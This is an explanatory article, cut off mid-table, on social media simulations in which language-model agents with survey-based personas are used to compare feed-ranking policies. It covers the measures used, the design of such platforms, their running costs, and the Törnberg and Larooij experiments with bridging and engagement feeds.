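# Simulating social media with persona-based language-model agents to study ranking and recommendation

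## What these simulations are and why researchers run them

An LLM social simulation is a computer simulation in which many artificial users interact in a shared environment, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, generates what each user writes and chooses. Some papers call the method "generative social simulation". For example, a simulation might have 500 users on an imitation of Twitter. At each step, the software picks one user, gives the model a feed of ten posts, and prompts it to choose that user's next action, such as writing about a news story, reposting one of the ten posts, or following an author. The software records the choice and moves on to another user. After several thousand steps, the simulation has produced a network of who follows whom and a collection of posts, a few of them popular. The researcher then changes only the rule that decides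 which ten posts appear and in what order, and reruns the simulation with the same 500 users. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a platform of roughly this size and design, built at the University of Amsterdam.

### Agents, personas and feeds

Each simulated user is an agent, distinguished from the others by its persona, a text describing the person the model is to play. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) gives an example built from one respondent's answers to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. The persona describes a married, non-religious, 32-year-old Californian with a graduate degree, a strong Democrat who works as a data analyst and likes wine tasting and podcasting. The model also writes a public biography from the persona, in this case at most 140 characters long,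 and other agents see this biography instead of the persona.

A language model continues text by computing how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picking one, adding it to the text, and repeating. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that developers first train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and then on worked examples and human ratings, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing them. Because of this second stage, researchers can set up an agent with a single sentence describing its persona. The model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same agent may react differently to the same feed on a second run. Researchers therefore run each version several times and average the results.

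What agents see depends on a ranking policy, which orders the posts in a user's feed, and a recommendation policy, which selects posts, accounts or items from outside the user's own connections. Larooij and Törnberg's ten-post feed needs both, since five posts come from accounts the agent follows and five from accounts it doesn't. The distinction blurs a little here because the agent receives all ten posts at once, so ranking matters mainly by determining which posts are included.

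The simplest ranking policy is chronological, newest first. Engagement ranking orders posts by the likes, comments or reposts they have received, or that the platform predicts they will receive. Bridging ranking favours posts that appeal across political camps. Designers judge that appeal by who liked a post or by running its text through a classifier, a program that scores writing for qualities such as empathy or reasoning. Among recommendation policies, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, distinguish suggesting a new connection, which changes the network for every later post, from showing a single post to a stranger, which does not change it.

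### From rule-based agents to language-model agents

Social scientists simulated groups long before language models existed. An agent-based model is a program that gives many agents rules of behaviour and lets them interact, so that researchers can watch what the group does. Today's opinion models developed from models of the 1950s and 1960s that had one basic rule: when two people interact, each moves towards the other by a fixed fraction of the distance between them. For example, if two people start at −0.5 and +0.5 on a scale from −1 to +1 and the fraction is one quarter, they move to −0.25 and +0.25 after one meeting, to −0.125 and +0.125 after a second, and so on towards zero. Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017), in *Models of Social Influence*, report that theorists proved that for a broad class of such models the group always ends in consensus, unless its network is split into pieces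 with no ties between them.

Real societies do not all end in consensus. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" to get two opposed camps instead. Later modellers found several answers. A population can settle into separate clusters if people listen only to those whose views are already close to theirs, and it can split into two hostile blocs if they also move further from views they dislike.

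The best-known demonstration that simple rules can produce group patterns concerns neighbourhoods. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1971) laid out 70 stars and zeros in a random row and supposed that each wanted at least half of its eight nearest neighbours to be of its own kind. Those that were dissatisfied moved to a spot where this was true. According to American Scientist (2013), residents who would be content with an even mix end up in enclaves where about 80 percent of their neighbours are like themselves. Schelling concluded that one usually cannot infer individual motives from the pattern of the group. Likewise, a split along party lines in a follower network need not mean that its members detest the other party.

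None of these agents can read or write a post. An opinion model represents a stance as a number, and Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues point out that it may treat a calm post and a furious one as the same if both express a stance of 0.6. A modeller can add more numbers for qualities such as anger or wit, but then has to invent a rule for how people respond to each. A language-model agent can read the text of a post and write a reply.

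Personas make an opinion's influence on behaviour harder to inspect. In a rule-based model, the researcher sets the strength of that influence in a rule that anyone can look up. A persona sentence such as "You strongly believe in X" doesn't specify a weight. Michailidis and colleagues observe that the language model infers how much that sentence should count relative to the others.

*From Plausible to Causal* (2026) traces the newer line of work to "populated prototypes", mock-ups of online communities that Joon Sung Park and colleagues filled with invented users so that designers could see how people might behave there before launch. The same group followed with Generative Agents, a small virtual town, in 2023. That year, Petter Törnberg and colleagues used language-model agents to compare news-feed algorithms. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts the field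 into simulations of single people, of small teams with a task, and of whole societies; an artificial social network belongs to the last group. Set-ups vary widely. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), for example, each agent receives 40 posts at each of 20 time steps and can like, comment, repost or follow, and the researchers either leave the feed alone or alter it in one of four ways.

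### Why simulate a network at all

One reason for running these simulations is that platforms have restricted the programming interfaces that researchers once used to collect posts and follower lists. Larooij and Törnberg cite this restriction as part of their case for simulating.

Even with better data, researchers would see only what happened on the platform. If angry posts spread widely under engagement ranking, the records would not show whether they would also have spread under a chronological feed. Comparing users who switched to a chronological feed with users who didn't helps only a little, because the two groups probably differed before the switch. On a live platform, users' choices, the design and the shape of the network are all hard to vary separately. In a simulation, researchers can hold the personas, the news and the starting network fixed and change only the ranking policy.

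*From Plausible to Causal* proposes making that counterfactual question more exact by using two quantities from the theory of causation. The probability of necessity applies after the fact. If a moderator introduced a rule and the forum calmed down, it is the chance that the forum would have stayed heated without the rule. The probability of sufficiency applies when a forum is heated and has no rule, and is the chance that introducing the rule would calm it. These probabilities can differ. If most heated forums cool off unaided within a week, calm may be quite likely to follow a rule even though the rule is rarely the reason for it.

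A randomized experiment on real users, or field experiment, also addresses the counterfactual, but its results are complicated by users' effects on one another. Suppose a platform gives a new ranking policy to a random 1 percent of its users. Someone in that group who follows 200 accounts follows, on average, two others who have the new feed. The other 198 keep posting to suit the old algorithm, so the supply of posts hardly changes. Anything the 1 percent do differently also affects the feeds of the comparison group. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a person gets a new feed while most others keep the old one, which may be a poor guide to what happens when everyone gets it. Experimenters can randomize whole communities instead, but follower networks seldom divide cleanly into communities. In a simulation, researchers can give every user the new policy.

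Barolo notes that trials on real platforms risk harming users and face legal and practical limits. It is hard to justify testing a feed on people if it might make them angrier. Simulations have practical limits too. Larooij and Törnberg needed several hours for each run of 500 agents over 10,000 steps, and Michailidis and colleagues cut their population from 500 to 200 for the most expensive of their four models.

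These reasons explain why researchers want a working simulation, but they aren't evidence that one works. Many modellers also have a more modest goal than prediction. According to *Integrating models of human behaviour between the individual and population levels*, which discusses agent-based models in general, such models are often better suited to exploring which mechanisms could produce a pattern than to forecasting real behaviour, because small changes in the starting conditions or rules can have large effects later. Larooij and Törnberg likewise set out to build a minimal platform that reproduces familiar patterns, without trying to copy any real platform.

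### The measures

Most simulation studies report some of the following numbers.

**The E–I index** measures homophily, the tendency to connect with people like oneself. Count the ties between parties (E, for external) and the ties within parties (I, for internal):

E–I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

With 10 cross-party ties and 90 within-party ties, the index is (10 − 90) / 100 = −0.8. A value of −1 means complete separation, and +1 means that every tie crosses party lines. The share of ties that cross party lines is easier to understand and equals (1 + index) / 2, so an index of −0.8 means that 10 percent of ties cross. Random ties give an index of about zero only if the two parties are the same size. If 80 percent of agents belong to one party and ties form at random, about 32 percent of ties cross and the index is about −0.36, even though no agent favors its own party.

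**The Gini coefficient** measures how unequally users share followers, or posts share reposts. Take the difference between every pair of users, counting each pair in both directions, add the differences up, and divide by twice the square of the number of users times the average:

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2 × n² × mean)

Four users with 1, 1, 2 and 6 followers have an average of 2.5. The six pairwise differences are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which sum to 16, or 32 when each pair is counted in both directions. Dividing 32 by 2 × 4² × 2.5 = 80 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.4. If one user had all ten followers, the coefficient would be 0.75, the maximum for four users. The maximum for 500 users is 0.998. Repost figures need some care because the coefficient is high whenever reposts are scarce. If 1,000 posts receive only 100 reposts in total, at least 900 posts get none, so the coefficient is at least 0.9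 however evenly the reposts are spread.

**The thermometer gap** measures affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Surveys ask for ratings from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers can put the same question to an agent:

gap = rating of own party − rating of other party

A person who rates their own party at 80 degrees and the other party at 25 has a gap of 55. If a second person rates their own party at 60 and the other at 45, their gap is 15, and the average gap for the two people is 35. That average would fall to 25 if both people rated the other party ten degrees higher, or if both rated their own party ten degrees lower.

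**Opinion variance** measures how spread out opinions are on a single issue. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues place opinions on a scale from −1 to +1, translating each of eleven verbal descriptions of a stance into a number, and take the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = Σ(opinion − mean opinion)² / n

Four agents at −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25. If they move to −1, −1, 1 and 1, the variance rises to 1, the maximum. Four agents all at 0.9 have a variance of 0 even though they are all close to the extreme, so the same researchers also report the average distance from neutral, which would be 0.9.

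Some researchers also test whether strong partisans attract more attention. They measure partisanship as the absolute difference between an agent's ratings of the Democrats and the Republicans, divided by 100, and correlate it with the agent's number of followers or reposts. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect linear relationship in which attention rises with partisanship.

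### Robustness and validity

Two questions apply to every simulated result. The first is whether it is robust, meaning that it would survive reasonable changes to the simulation, such as another language model, a reworded persona, a longer feed or a fresh set of random draws. Flache and colleagues warned in 2017 that even "seemingly innocent changes in the assumptions" of rule-based models could alter their predictions profoundly. Simulations with language-model agents contain many more assumptions, since every sentence of every persona is one. Michailidis and colleagues ask for both the direction and the size of an effect in several models. This seems right, because if a new feed raises the E–I index by 0.10 with one model and by 0.01 with another, the two agree on the direction but on very little of practical interest. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without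 Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for such checks before researchers make scientific claims from these simulations.

The second question is whether the result is valid, meaning whether it tells us something true about people. Flache and colleagues distinguish calibration, which grounds the assumptions about individuals in evidence, from validation, which compares what the model produces with what real groups do. Believable agents are therefore not enough, and *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) criticizes the habit of treating them as proof of a sound simulation. Matching one real-world number is not enough either. One simulated network might reach a realistic share of cross-party ties because its agents avoid opponents, and another because its feed rarely shows them any. The two networks would respond quite differently to a feed with more opponents in it. Larooij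 and Törnberg's review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), argues that language models may make validation harder than it was for rule-based models, because the inner workings of language models are so hard to interpret.

A result can be robust without being valid. Developers train their language models on much of the same web text, so five models could all exaggerate partisan behavior in the same way, and a finding that depended on this exaggeration would appear in all five and still be wrong about people. A result that changes with the wording of the persona is worse, because it gives no single prediction to test against real users until someone knows which wording matches them most closely.

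## How a simulated platform is built and run

### The town that later designs drew on

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built a small virtual town with 25 inhabitants, and many later simulations borrowed from its design. The town looks like a simple video game, with a café, a pharmacy, a college and a park. The researchers described each inhabitant in one paragraph. The pharmacist's paragraph covers his wish to help customers, his wife and son, his good opinion of an old neighbour, and two neighbours he knows of but has never met. A language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, then produced what the inhabitants said and did.

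A language model keeps no record of earlier requests. It works only from the text in its prompt, and in 2023 a prompt had no room for a character's whole history. Park and colleagues therefore gave each character a memory stream, a running list of sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty", each stored with the time of the event and the time when the program last used it. Before a character acted, the program scored every memory and copied the highest scorers into the prompt, as many as would fit:

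score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by half a percent for every game hour since the program last retrieved the memory. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the event happens. It rated cleaning up a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8. Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the current situation. To compute it, the program converts both texts into long lists of numbers called embeddings and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when the texts are about the same thing.

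Before adding the three parts, the program rescales each so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Rescaling matters most for recency, which falls only to 0.995⁴⁸, or about 0.79, over the simulation's two game days and would otherwise hardly affect the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a student is discussing a chemistry test. The memory of this morning's breakfast might score 1.0 for recency, 0 for importance and 0.1 for relevance, a total of 1.1. The memory of a teacher's advice from yesterday might score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, a total of 1.8, so the advice goes into the prompt ahead of the breakfast.

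Characters needed more than a list of events to draw sensible conclusions. When the researchers asked a simulated student named Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, the model picked the dormitory neighbour he passed most often but hardly knew. The researchers then added a step called reflection. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events summed to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day, the program gave the model the character's 100 latest memories and asked for three broad questions that those memories could answer. It then retrieved memories relevant to each question and asked the model for five insights, with the evidence for each. The program added the insights to the memory stream, where the model could use them to form further insights. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

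Agents also needed plans. Without one, an agent named Klaus ate lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one, because each lunch was reasonable for the time of day. The model therefore drafted each agent's day in five to eight parts, split those into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes, and revised the plan if something happened that called for a reaction.

To evaluate believability, Park and colleagues had 100 people each watch a replay of a character's life and rank five sets of answers to interview questions, such as what the character would be doing at ten the next morning. One set came from the full design, three from versions that lacked some or all of the memory types, and one from human crowdworkers writing in character. Removing one component while holding the rest fixed, to see what it contributes, is called ablation. Here it indicated that observation, reflection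 and planning each made the answers more believable. The most common errors were missed memories, invented embellishments and overly formal speech.

The characters were fictional, so nobody could compare their answers with those of a real pharmacist or student. In the town's best-known episode, the researchers gave one character the idea of a Valentine's Day party, the news spread by word of mouth over two days, and five characters turned up at the café. This is good evidence that information can spread through such a simulation and change what agents do later, but the study didn't test whether five guests would be realistic for a real town of 25.

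### Turning a survey respondent into an agent

Builders of simulated platforms have mostly dropped the daily schedule, since an agent on an imitation of Twitter has no daily activities to plan. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023) also dropped memory. Their 500 agents, which ran on GPT-3.5, differed only in their personas and in what the program showed them.

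Each persona is based on a respondent to the 2020 American National Election Studies who reported using Twitter. A short program turns survey answers into sentences such as "You voted for Joe Biden in 2020" and skips questions the respondent left blank. Some answers control the software instead of entering the persona. The respondent's news sources determine which headlines the agent can share, and how often the respondent uses social media determines how often the agent gets a turn. If the respondent often discusses politics, the persona includes the sentence "You like to argue about politics". If the respondent never does, the program leaves politics out of the persona and mentions hobbies such as fishing.

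The strongest sentences in a persona come from the survey's feeling thermometers. Under the rule Michailidis and colleagues give, a rating of 90 or more puts a person or group on a "love" list, and a rating of 10 or less puts it on a "hate" list. If a respondent gave scientists 95, journalists 89, the police 70, the National Rifle Association 11 and Donald Trump 0, the persona would include the statements that this person loves scientists and hates Donald Trump. It would omit the other three ratings, although two of them missed a list by one degree. The 32-year-old Californian persona described earlier has four entries on its love list, including Joe Biden and journalists, and three on its hate list, but also contains the sentence "You consider yourself slightly liberal".

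Törnberg and colleagues determine party from the difference between a respondent's ratings of the two parties, not from the respondent's self-chosen label, because many people who call themselves independent clearly favour one side. A respondent who gives the Democrats 92 and the Republicans 8 scores (8 − 92) / 100 = −0.84 and is described as "a strong Democrat". Someone with no preference gets the description "You prefer neither party".

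A survey doesn't describe a whole person, so the researchers then had the language model add a name, hobbies, favourite sports teams and "specific political opinions" that would fit the description. Larooij and Törnberg had it infer an occupation and more detailed hobbies. These additions make the posts more varied, but they reflect the model's associations rather than the respondents' answers. If the model tends to make strong Democrats data analysts who enjoy wine tasting, the platform will have many such users, whatever the respondents' real jobs and hobbies. Opinions added this way are more worrying than hobbies, since the respondent may not hold them.

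Finally, the model condenses the persona into the public biography. In Michailidis and colleagues' version, every request made on an agent's behalf includes its persona, while other agents see the biography only when deciding whether to follow that agent.

### One turn at a time

Each turn follows the outline given earlier. Michailidis and Santos (2026), in *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, add that an agent may also do nothing, and that it decides whether to follow an author only after reposting one of the author's posts and seeing the author's biography. Larooij and Törnberg also supply ten headlines per turn, which the program picks at random from a collection of 210,000 news items. In outline, their platform works like this:

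```
for each sampled respondent:
    persona   = sentences from survey answers + details added by the model
    biography = model(persona, "write a short public profile")

repeat 10,000 times:
    agent     = one agent, picked at random
    feed      = 5 posts from accounts the agent follows
              + 5 posts from other accounts, picked by the feed rule
    headlines = 10 random news items
    choice    = model(agent's persona, feed, headlines)

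    if choice is "share a headline":
        publish the agent's comment as a new post
    if choice is "repost":
        add 1 to the post's repost count
        pass the post on to the agent's followers
        answer = model(agent's persona, author's biography, follower count)
        if answer is "follow":
            add a tie from the agent to the author
```

A new tie can form only after a repost. An agent cannot follow a colleague, or a celebrity it has heard of elsewhere, so the feed determines who can gain followers. The loop also makes agents more active than most people. In Larooij and Törnberg's base runs, 52.5 percent of turns ended in a repost and 47.4 percent in a new post, so agents almost never read their feeds without posting or reposting.

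The wording of the prompts also matters. Törnberg and colleagues published the full prompts for their 2023 platform. When an agent comments, the model must choose one post that the persona "is likely to react to emotionally", and it may use "sarcasm or irony, swear, criticize, threat, lie, and engage in personal attacks". The rule for liking is stricter: "Only like messages that you endorse, and that you feel positive about." The researchers note that developers train language models to be more polite than real social media users. With these prompts, the toxicity of the simulated posts was close to that of real tweets from the United States.

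The prompts help set the overall level of anger on this platform. A comparison between two feeds is more reliable than a measurement of that level because both feeds use the same prompts, though politer prompts might shrink the difference. Under the simulation's rule for likes, a like from the other party always means approval, whereas on a real platform it can be ironic or absent-minded. This rule suits a bridging ranking that counts such likes.

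Comment length is also a modelling decision, because a chatbot asked for a comment tends to write a paragraph unless it is given a limit. Törnberg and colleagues fitted a curve to the lengths of 300,000 real tweets and drew a word count from it for each comment. Half of these word counts are below about 11.

### Six posts under four ranking policies

In a small example of the feed rule with invented numbers, the program chooses three of six posts for a feed and breaks ties in favour of the newer post.

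| Post | Author's party | Age in minutes | Reposts | Likes from the other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Democrat | 50 | 9 | 0 |
| B | Republican | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| C | Democrat | 60 | 4 | 5 |
| D | Republican | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| E | Democrat | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| F | Republican | 30 | 0 | 3 |

Each policy puts the posts in a different order, and an agent sees only the first three.

| Ranking policy | In the feed | Left out |
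|---|---|---|
| Engagement (most reposts first) | A, B, D | C, E, F |
| Chronological (newest first) | E, B, F | D, A, C |
| Inverse engagement (fewest reposts first) | F, E, D | C, B, A |
| Cross-party likes (most first) | C, F, B | E, D, A |

Post A comes first under engagement ranking and last under cross-party likes because it is popular only with its own side. Post C is the oldest of the six and would drop out of a chronological feed, but it is the one that appeals most to the other party.

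Now suppose that the platform ranks posts by engagement and that one agent already follows the author of C. The agent sees C among the posts from accounts it follows and reposts it. C now has five reposts to D's four, so the next agent's feed is A, B, C. This agent may never have come across C's author before. It can repost C too, which would put C further ahead, and it can follow the author, which would give the author's later posts a better chance of reaching it. D is no longer in the feed, so it can gain reposts only from agents that see it some other way.

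The same repost would not have changed any of the other three feeds. Inverse engagement ranks popular posts lower, so if an agent reposts D from the feed in the table, D's count rises to five and C replaces it. Under cross-party likes, the effect of a like depends on the party of the agent who gives it. One like from a Republican would bring E level with B, and E would take third place because it is newer.

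A program can also pick posts at random instead of taking the top three. If each post's chance is proportional to its reposts, A has a 9 in 24 chance of filling the first place, and the repost raises C's chance from 4 in 24 (17 percent) to 5 in 25 (20 percent). Popular posts have a smaller advantage this way, but being shown can still bring reposts that make them more likely to be shown again. F has no reposts, so it never appears unless the programmer gives every post a minimum chance.

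Policies with the same name can differ in practice. Larooij and Törnberg's chronological condition changes only the five posts from strangers, and the other half of the feed still comes from accounts the agent follows. Michailidis and colleagues' chronological feed shows the ten most recent posts. An agent that follows seven accounts will see an even split in Larooij and Törnberg's feed but mostly strangers in Michailidis and colleagues', so the two conditions could easily lead to different networks.

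### Other design choices

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) divide a simulation into four parts. The environment includes the feed and the permitted actions. Each agent combines a model, instructions, a persona, a memory and a procedure for reasoning. The engine determines who acts and when, and the evaluation covers everything the researchers measure. They complain that builders of existing software entangle these parts, which makes it hard to find out which part caused a surprising result. Their open-source package, SiliSocS, lets a researcher replace one part through a settings file without changing the others.

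Platforms differ most from the 2023 town in their agents' memory. An agent without memory cannot hold a grudge, tire of a topic or gradually change its mind, because its persona reads the same on the last turn as on the first. Only the feed and the network carry any history. But Sarangi and colleagues point out that a long history can fill up the prompt, and that the small models researchers often use for large simulations perform worse as prompts get longer.

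Ferraro, Galli and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Based Modelling Meets Generative AI in Social Network Simulations*, use one database for both memory and the feed. It stores every agent's actions and posts. Before each turn, the program retrieves a few posts by others for the agent to read, either ones that match its preferences or ones picked at random, so retrieval also serves as a recommendation policy. Using one database this way keeps prompts short, but the researchers call it a simplified approximation of the methods platforms use.

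Another choice is whether the network can change. Törnberg and colleagues fixed it in advance. Each of their agents follows 30 others, and the chance that two agents are connected falls as the gap between their partisan scores grows:

chance of a tie ∝ 1 − |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|ᴴ

Here P is the partisan score from −1 to +1 and H is a parameter for homophily. With H set to 1, two Democrats at −0.6 and −0.4 get a weight of 0.8, while the Democrat at −0.6 and a mild Republican at +0.2 get 0.2. Pairs more than one point apart get a negative weight, which must mean no tie in practice. The researchers therefore built segregation into this follower network in advance, and their E–I index measures likes and comments. In Larooij and Törnberg's platform, the ties form during the run and the E–I index measures the ties themselves, so the two values are not directly comparable.

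A third option is to use a real network. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a simulation in which researchers created 20,000 agents from census records, placed them at random on a network of real Twitter users from a 2012 study, and ran one round for each of the 30 days before an election. Random placement preserves the shape of the real network, including its few accounts with huge followings, but similar people no longer tend to be near one another unless the researchers restore that pattern in a later step.

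Researchers also have to decide which agents act when. Larooij and Törnberg pick agents at random, so all agents are about equally active. Törnberg and colleagues favour agents based on respondents who reported heavy use, and they stopped after about one simulated day, when 30 percent of the agents had liked and commented. Ferraro and colleagues go through all the agents in order. This choice matters for any measure of inequality, because an agent that posts ten times as often has ten times as many chances to be reposted.

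Ready-made software saves researchers some of this work but makes some of the choices in advance. S³, from 2023, runs on GPT-3.5. Its agents read messages, update an emotional state and then write or reshare posts. According to Ferraro and colleagues, it describes users mainly by gender, age and occupation and exposes every user equally to all the others, so it is a poor starting point for studying feeds unless a researcher adds a feed to it. Michailidis and colleagues also cite Y Social and OASIS. Rossetti and colleagues introduced Y Social in 2024 as a "digital twin", a working software copy of a social media platform. OASIS is designed to handle up to a million agents.

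### What one run costs

Model requests take up most of the time and money. The number of requests in one of Larooij and Törnberg's runs can be roughly estimated from the actions they report. Each of the 10,000 turns needs at least one request to choose an action. The 52.5 percent of turns that end in a repost need another for the follow decision, which adds 5,250. Completing the personas and writing the biographies takes perhaps 1,000 more. That makes about 16,000 requests, or 26,000 if the program chooses the type of action and its content separately. At one second per request, 16,000 requests take about four and a half hours, in line with the "several hours" they report.

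They ran the base platform and six altered versions five times each, 35 runs in all, so the experiment needed more than half a million requests. A memory stream like that of the 2023 town would have required many more. If the model had rated the importance of each of the ten posts in every feed with a separate request, each run would have needed another 100,000 requests.

Running agents in parallel saves time, but 50 agents run at once all read the platform as it stood before any of them acted. In the worked example, the repost of C could change the next agent's feed only because that agent waited for the first to act.

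Running a model on one's own computer avoids the fees but is still slow. Ferraro and colleagues simulated 100 agents for ten rounds on a laptop, using a small open model, Dolphin 2.1 Mistral 7B. A run took about 15 hours, or 54 seconds per turn.

These costs explain why simulated agents get so few turns. Larooij and Törnberg's agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini in 2025, had 20 turns each on average and ended with about seven followers. Michailidis and colleagues gave theirs an average of ten. When they switched to the more expensive gpt-5.4-mini in 2026, they cut the population from 500 agents to 200 and the number of steps from 5,000 to 2,000, which kept the average at ten turns. The smaller platform is still not quite the same experiment, because a feed of ten posts covers a larger share of what 200 agents write than of what 500 write. Ten or twenty turns also can't represent years of habit,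 however good the model is.

### Surveys, past posts and interviews

Personas can be built from social media posts instead of a survey. Ferraro and colleagues collected tweets from the six months around the 2020 US election, removed accounts that a detection tool had flagged as bots, and selected 100 users, 73 of them Republican and 27 Democratic. A language model then inferred each user's personality traits (such as "outspoken" or "critical"), interests and political preferences from their original tweets, and these inferences made up the persona.

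*Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* took a third route.

For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a language model qualitative interviews with 1,052 people about their lives and had it answer questions as each person. The agents reproduced participants' answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

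A survey such as the American National Election Studies covers people who rarely post, asks everyone the same questions, and lets other researchers rebuild the personas exactly if they know the rules for creating them, but it doesn't show how respondents write. Past posts show a user's tone and favourite topics, but they exist only for people who post, and a dataset often includes only their posts about one subject. A keen gardener may therefore seem interested only in partisan politics if the dataset contains only election tweets. Testing also risks being circular, because agents built from someone's tweets ought to use similar keywords to that person, so a keyword match is weak evidence about how they would respond to a new feed.

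Michailidis and colleagues emphasize that people in interviews dwell on what matters to them. A survey records a position on every question, whether or not the respondent cares about it, and the persona then presents all of these positions as equally important. A man who gave the Republican Party a rating of 5 might spend a whole interview on his children and his job, and an agent built from the transcript would have far less reason to bring up Republicans. However, interviews take more work. Researchers who want to simulate voters from another country or decade can often download a survey, but they would have to conduct the interviews themselves, which is no longer possible for past decades.

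## Simulation experiments that change how the feed is ranked

Two experiments that Petter Törnberg worked on appear to conflict on how much the ranking of a feed matters. In the 2023 experiment, a bridging feed brought simulated Democrats and Republicans into frequent and fairly polite contact. In 2025, Maik Larooij and Törnberg tried six changes to a simulated platform, including a bridging feed, and the agents still followed their own side almost exclusively. Much of the conflict comes from design differences that are easy to miss because both studies use the word "bridging".

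### Three feeds on one simulated day

Törnberg and colleagues studied whether a platform could bring people with opposing views into contact without making them more hostile. They ran three versions of a platform with the same 500 GPT-3.5 agents and set all three on 1 July 2020. The model's training data ends just before that date, so it covers the background to the day's news but not what happened next. Agents chose one of 15 news stories, on subjects such as the pandemic, the Black Lives Matter protests and the cancelled minor league baseball season, and shared it with a comment. Other agents then liked posts and replied to them.

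One version of the feed showed each agent posts from the 30 accounts it followed, with the most liked and commented-on posts first. Another used the same ranking but drew on posts from everyone. The bridging version also drew on everyone's posts but ranked them by likes from agents in the party opposed to the author's.

The researchers measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automated tool that scores how likely a reader is to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Their E–I index is based on comments and likes, and the last two columns show it as the share of these that crossed party lines.

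| Feed | Toxicity | E–I, comments | E–I, likes | Cross-party comments | Cross-party likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts, by engagement | 0.09 | −0.89 | −0.97 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| All accounts, by engagement | 0.13 | −0.70 | −0.78 | 15% | 11% |
| All accounts, by likes from the opposing party | 0.07 | +0.33 | −0.18 | 66.5% | 41% |

Including posts from all accounts in the engagement-ranked feed raised toxicity by nearly half, to a level close to that of real tweets. When the researchers read the simulated timeline, they saw agents replying to upsetting posts from the other side. Each reply counted as engagement, so the ranking showed the offending post to more agents, some of whom also replied.

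The bridging feed had far more contact across party lines and the lowest toxicity of the three. The researchers had expected it to be less toxic than the other open feed, but it was also less toxic than the feed in which agents mostly talked to their own side. The two feeds that draw on all accounts make the fairest comparison because they differ only in ranking. Toxicity was 0.07 in the bridging feed compared with 0.13 in the other open feed, and the cross-party share of comments was 66.5 percent compared with 15 percent.

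The bridging rule selects posts that the other party has already liked, so the high share of cross-party likes is partly a result of the selection. The comments and toxicity scores are better evidence of improvement because the rule doesn't use them.

The comment results may also partly reflect the simulated population having more Democrats than Republicans. On a platform with 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, where every agent sees every post and likes one in ten from the other side, a Republican's post would get six cross-party likes and a Democrat's would get four. Ranking by the number of cross-party likes would then fill the top of the feed with Republican posts. If agents commented at random on those posts, 60 percent of the comments would come from Democrats replying to Republicans, and the E–I index would be +0.2 although nobody had become more open to the other side. Ranking by the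 proportion of opponents who liked a post would avoid this problem.

Bridging may also have worked partly by changing which topics were discussed. Törnberg and colleagues noticed that the bridging timeline gave prominence to topics that cut across the political divide, such as LGBTQ representation in country music. A platform might well want that, but it's different from getting people to discuss abortion or policing calmly, and an average toxicity score can't distinguish the two.

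The published results give one figure per feed and don't show how much it varied between runs. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that the same prompts could produce substantially different results on another model, or even on the same one. They planned to have human respondents rate the simulation's realism and the quality of its conversations, but had not done so when they released the study. The University of Amsterdam's record still lists *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* as a first-version preprint from October 2023. The result is therefore a promising demonstration with a model that is now very old, and the size of the effect is not a reliable estimate for people.

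### Six changes to a network that grows

Larooij and Törnberg let the follower network grow during the run, so they could test whether a feed changes it. They ran the platform described earlier five times for each condition, with 500 GPT-4o-mini agents and 10,000 steps per run. In the baseline, the five posts from accounts an agent didn't follow were highly reposted ones.

The baseline network had an E–I index of −0.84, so only 8 percent of ties crossed party lines. Attention was very unequal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts. Scarce reposts produce a high coefficient by themselves, but the inequality in the simulation is well above what scarcity explains. The reported actions imply roughly 5,250 reposts for 4,740 posts, and distributing those reposts at random would give a coefficient of about 0.5. Distributing followers at random, at about seven per agent,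 would give about 0.2.

The evidence that the platform amplified partisans is much weaker. An agent's partisanship had a correlation of 0.11 with its number of followers and 0.09 with the number of reposts it received. Larooij and Törnberg call this effect modest, which seems right, since partisanship accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in each (the square of the correlation).

They then made six changes, one at a time. The first four alter which outside posts enter the feed, and the last two alter what agents can see about one another.

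| Intervention | What changes | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | The outside posts are the newest ones, whatever their repost counts | Attention more equal, but more closely linked to partisanship |
| Inverse engagement | The outside posts are mostly ones with few reposts | Attention somewhat more equal; little change in segregation |
| Out-partisan boost | The outside posts come mainly from the other party | Little change; agents still favour their own side |
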